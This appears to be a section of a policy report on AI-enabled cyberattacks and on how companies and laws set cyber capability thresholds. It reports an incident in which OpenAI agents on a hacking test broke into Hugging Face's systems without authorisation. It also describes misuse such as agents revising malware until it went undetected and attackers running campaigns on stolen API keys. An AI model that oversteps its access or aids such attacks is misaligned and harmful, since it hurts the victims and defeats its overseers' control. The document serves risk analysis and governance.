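Some outside security researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. They had little to check, because Anthropic's report names no victims and contains none of the technical traces that defenders could use to recognise the attack. Anthropic based its 80–90% estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but gave no calculation. A rate of several operations per second is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but ordinary attack scripts also run that fast.

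It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If an agent scans a thousand services and a person decides which one to attack, the agent has done nearly all of the actions and perhaps half of the thinking. Anthropic benefits when its models seem capable, although here it also had to admit that its safeguards had failed for a time. Even on a sceptical reading, an agent carried out many linked steps against real networks under light supervision. Most of the targets apparently were not breached, and there is no way to know how many the group would have broken into without Claude.

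### Misuse recorded since then

Later incidents were not all misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treats this as unauthorised action by the models because no user had asked for it.

The espionage campaign was unusual among the cases of misuse Anthropic has found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network. Most used it to write code before an attack, and few relied on it to adapt to a live network, the ability that the 2024 studies treated as decisive.

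That contrast may be exaggerated, because an account that Anthropic bans early never reaches the later stages. The researchers also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify. Still, lateral movement was the clearest sign of a dangerous account. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's risk scale from 0 to 100, while the whole group averaged 46.8.

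Access to an agent was a much weaker sign of risk. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and accounts limited to the chat interface, the API or the agent tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. The espionage group scored the maximum of 100, though it used 30 attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold, which let Claude chain the techniques together. The risk scale is Anthropic's own and combines judgments of the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact. It is useful for ranking cases but cannot independently confirm what made them dangerous.

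The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The researchers also saw more people with little or moderate skill using Claude during live operations, which would be a real change in how they misused it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that many kinds of attacker had adopted the espionage group's way of working. In most of the hacking cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it stole. Other cases involved surveillance systems for identifying dissidents and a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users.

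One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products were detecting the group's malware and, if so, kept revising the malware until it went undetected. Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used agents to copy login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and the agents did nearly all the work.

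A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations and ran a program that searched for new flaws even while its members were away. In one month, one part of the program produced more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic argues from cases like these that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but both undergraduates were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, who took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, is a better example of what one person can do. Some of those records showed people's political opinions.

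Anthropic selected all of these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Its estimates of how much the AI helped are also judgments, since nobody ran the same attacks without it. The 2026 report gives technical traces for several of the operations, which makes it easier to check than the 2025 report, but it covers only Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no record with the model's developer, so company reports will tend to miss that kind of misuse however common it becomes.

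The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. (An API key is a code that identifies who is using a company's models and who pays.) Members of the extortion group also switched to a victim's keys when they found any. Stolen keys weaken any safeguard that relies on knowing the user, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. They also let attackers run agents at somebody else's expense, so cost limits attackers less than the prices of simulated attacks suggest.

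Anthropic found hacking with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none with the stronger Fable and Mythos. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce the stronger models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and spent part of its campaign trying more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it never got access to the model. The safeguards and access rules may well have worked, though the record would also omit any attacker who evaded detection.

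## Capability thresholds in company policies and law

Anthropic and OpenAI both put stricter limits on their strongest models than on their other models. Companies decide which models need stricter limits by comparing each one with capability thresholds. A threshold in a policy differs from a threshold in test scores.

In test scores, a threshold is a point where performance jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's Zero Energy network and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it completed, so on that test there is a threshold somewhere between them. In a policy, a threshold is the level at which a company or government decides certain duties begin. Neither performance nor risk has to jump at that level, just as drivers need a definite speed limit even though a 30 mph road does not suddenly become dangerous at 31. A policy threshold is badly placed if it covers harmless models or if models can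 cause the harm before they reach it, and it is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several ways to set thresholds. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The likelihood and severity of harm are what people care about, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Most companies therefore use capability thresholds, which are more closely related to harm than computing power is and easier to assess than the harm itself. Others use outcome thresholds, which are based on how much the model would help bring about a specified harmful scenario. In cybersecurity, most company thresholds depend on whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it can carry out a whole attack without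 a person.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

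A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- **Exploits:** it can find previously unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity and in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- **Whole attacks:** it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

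"Hardened" means set up to resist attack. A model could meet the exploit condition by producing exploits that a person would then have to use, without attacking anyone itself. It could meet the whole-attack condition using only known flaws and stolen passwords, as long as the strategy was new.

Neither condition tests tool use itself. The exploit condition, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, begins with "a tool-augmented model", so it applies to a model that already has tools. When OpenAI explained the level in September 2026, it described what a model can do "with the right tools and access". A success that depends on extra software can therefore still count against the model, which partly answers the question that scaffolds such as Incalmo raise. But the wording doesn't specify which tools and what access are "right", or whether a model's rating should change when somebody writes a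 better scaffold.

The levels measure a model's capabilities, regardless of which requests it refuses. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 1.5% for Sol. OpenAI rated both models High, although this difference affected who could use them.

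### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, announced that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were Critical. Before reaching a conclusion, OpenAI moved higher-risk work into isolated test environments, strengthened the protection of the model's parameters, and monitored Astra's reasoning whenever it ran as an agent, including in training. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Three days after the announcement, Axios reported that Astra had "reached" critical hacking abilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI's.

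OpenAI also restricted Astra's access to networks and tools. If a model is dangerous only with the right tools, removing some of them is about the most direct safeguard. But the restriction makes the model less useful, and it works only where OpenAI controls the scaffold.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It based this on Astra's performance on ExploitBench and on OpenAI's newer version of that test, and on experts' tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. One attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

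This evidence fits the exploit condition, the one OpenAI paraphrased when it announced the rating. OpenAI's published examples cover fewer systems than the word "many" suggests, although Irregular's tests found more unknown flaws in widely used software. Support for the whole-attack condition came later, when AISI reported that Astra had taken over Zero Energy given only a goal. Nobody was actively defending that network, so how well this result fits the condition depends on what counts as a hardened target.

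OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The company delayed parts of development and release for several weeks. It trained Astra to refuse more and limited access to the model's most advanced abilities. It also improved its safeguards' use of context across conversations, which should help against users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. New monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. Like other requests for approval, this review mainly protects against an agent that oversteps, not against deliberate misuse.

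Some of that summer's delays came from a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks afterward. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, four days before it announced the rating. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold and how much to the incident.

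OpenAI may release a model rated Critical once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It announced that judgment about Astra together with the rating. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and earns money from the release. AISI could check Astra's abilities by running it on a cyber range, but checking that the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder for an outsider.

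### Google's and Anthropic's thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines its cyber threshold by an outcome. A model reaches the threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't mention tools or autonomy. Elsewhere, the document lists tool use among several general abilities that Google expects to evaluate when it assesses risk. Google also tries to test each model with suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it.

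Because no test measures expected harm directly, Google sets an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a copy published by ConductAtlas, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The same was true of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, although the newer model was better at cyber tasks. The two levels are evidently far apart, and deciding where a model falls between them requires judgment.

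If a model reaches the critical level, Google has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it outside the company. Google may take other companies' models into account when judging that risk. If a rival model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing Google's own adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but in mid-2026 open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so Google could use the same argument to justify weaker safeguards on almost any ability within a year, even as the total danger grew.

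The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, none of which is for cyber capabilities. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, and one is about automating research. The fourth, on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, comes closest to naming tool use. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. These features must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It mainly covers AI systems that undermine the people relying on them, rather than criminals who use AI systems.

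The Frontier Model Forum's list of thresholds as of January 2026 quotes an older Anthropic policy about models that could significantly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February and covers cyber offence in a separate framework, which it publishes to comply with Californian law. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, so a company can restrict a model for this reason without a cyber threshold in its main safety policy.

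| Threshold | Tools | Autonomy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not named | Named, as automation | Attackers can operate on a larger scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | Assumed | Named | None required |
| Google, cyber | Only as something to test | Not named | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, high-stakes misalignment | Access to sensitive assets | Named | Plausible sabotage that makes catastrophe more likely |
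| Meta, first cyber level | Not named | Named, as automation | Takeover of a well-protected company network |

The usual labels for these thresholds can be misleading. The Forum classifies Google's as a capability threshold and Meta's as an outcome threshold. But evaluators could use a cyber range to test for Meta's outcome, the automated takeover of a fully updated corporate network, while they couldn't use one to determine whether expected harm has risen to a severe scale, which is Google's criterion.

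The duties that follow from a threshold have also changed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

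### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act mentions access to tools more directly than most company thresholds do. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. As adopted in 2024, these include the model's size, training data and number of users, as well as benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

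The annex sets no threshold for autonomy or tool use, so the ability to call tools would not by itself make a model a systemic risk. The leading models probably all exceed the computing threshold, so the criterion on autonomy and tools is more likely to matter for a smaller model that is unusually good at acting on its own.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives more detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company policy based mainly on the code might look like. Under this policy, the company always assesses four risks, including cyber offence. The policy defines that risk by its outcome, which is that a model makes large, sophisticated attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. The August 2025 version lists tool use both as an ability of the model and as an affordance, meaning something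 the model's circumstances allow it to do. The two can differ. For example, a model that is poor at using tools may still have access to a company's entire network.

The example policy leaves each company to define its own risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached. METR notes that the code does not prescribe tiers, and offers one as an illustration. A model reaches METR's tier if it can carry out damaging attacks autonomously for no more than human experts would cost. In practice, this means solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The developer would then have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours.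 This suggests that the best models passed METR's tier within about nine months of its August draft, although one simulated network is not a representative set of challenges.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to comply with it, but gives them considerable freedom over its contents. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is somewhat circular, since the laws build on thresholds that companies invented and still largely let companies choose them. The main gain is that a company can no longer quietly ignore a threshold it has published.

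### Which stages of an attack become cheaper

A test score does not show how much harm a model would add. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed connecting the two by asking whether AI makes the expensive parts of an attack cheaper. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents, to choose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They compared this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to track inflation.

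The researchers divided each attack into stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the final aim, such as stealing data. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They used records of breaches from the security company Mandiant and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was, relative to the others, in past attacks.

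A simple formula shows why bottlenecks matter. If stage $i$ costs $c_i$ without AI, and AI removes a fraction $r_i$ of that cost, the attacker saves this share of the total:

$$\text{saving} = \frac{\sum_i r_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If an attack takes two days of research on the target, 20 days to find a flaw and three days to write the malware, an AI that does all the research saves the attacker 8% of the work. An AI that halves the time needed to find a flaw saves 40%. A model could therefore score very well on a test of an easy stage but make little difference to attackers.

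To test the bottleneck skills, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular. They ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved both of the simplest challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones, for a total of 11. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and identification, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws.

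The model often got commands slightly wrong, for example by using an input that did not exist, and it tended to repeat small variations of a failed approach. The researchers suggested that it did better at avoiding detection because those challenges required fewer long sequences of perfectly written commands. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly offered them speed and scale.

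Those results are now out of date. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every single-skill task that involved finding and exploiting flaws, but at only 52% of those that involved evading detection. The order has reversed, although the tasks were different and the figures are not directly comparable. Rodriguez and colleagues noted that finding an unknown flaw can take experts months. If that was one of the stages that took the most work in 2025, AI has since improved most where it saves attackers the most work.

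The method still needs a way to convert a success rate into a cost, which the challenges do not provide. A model that exploits 6% of flaws might save an attacker nothing if a person has to check all the failures, but it might save a great deal if attempts are cheap and a program can check them.

### Would tool use make a good trigger?

Tool use has advantages as a trigger for safety duties because it is easy to test and models acquire it early. OpenAI's models had built-in function calling in June 2023, more than three years before the company rated one of them Critical. A careful test for tool use would also miss few agents that could carry out an attack alone.

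A tool-use threshold also covers ordinary, useful models. Suppose 100 new models come out, of which 95 can use tools, including two that can take over a company's network. The threshold would catch the two dangerous models and 93 others. Duties strict enough for those two would be far too strict for an assistant that books meetings. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Few people would accept such interruptions from a calendar assistant, so regulators would be under pressure to weaken the duties for everyone, including the developers of the two dangerous models.

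Anthropic's 2023 policy used a related trigger, requiring stronger safeguards once a model showed a certain level of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to keep itself running and copy itself without help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and had since decided that this level of ability did not justify the stricter standard. Autonomous replication is much harder than calling a tool, so if it was too low a threshold for stronger safeguards, tool use is too.

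Outcome thresholds are closer to what people want to prevent, and they apply whichever ability causes the harm, but developers may recognise the outcome late or disagree about whether it has happened. One of Google's thresholds for AI research is reached only when a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so nobody can identify it beforehand. Anthropic revised a similar threshold in both April and July 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice. In February, Anthropic (2026) had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Late recognition could be damaging in cybersecurity, where the criminals who used agents to copy login tokens from more than 40 organisations needed only about 34 hours.

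Outcomes also depend on the world outside the model. If most companies install security fixes faster, the same model may cause less harm, so a model would have to be more capable to reach a threshold based on expected harm. This is sensible in principle, but it requires developers to forecast what defenders will do as well as what their models can do.

OpenAI's whole-attack condition and Meta's first cyber level are a reasonable compromise. Both describe an ability that is close to the harm and that evaluators can test for on a cyber range before release. But the tests need realistic ranges, and the Frontier Model Forum reports little agreement on what counts as good security practice. These thresholds may also give developers little notice. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, in July 2026, and by August 7 it could not rule out that its next model was Critical. Lower levels,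 such as High or Google's alert threshold, are useful because they give developers time to prepare the safeguards needed at the next level.

Tool access is more promising as a reason to retest a model. In the November 2025 version of METR's example policy, the developer runs a quick set of evaluations before giving a model new tools, and fuller ones if the model's abilities or circumstances change materially. This makes sense because the same model can do much more in a better scaffold. A developer can follow the rule for its own products and internal agents, but it has less control over the tools that customers connect to a hosted model. If the model is open-weight, the developer usually won't know that anyone has connected a tool.
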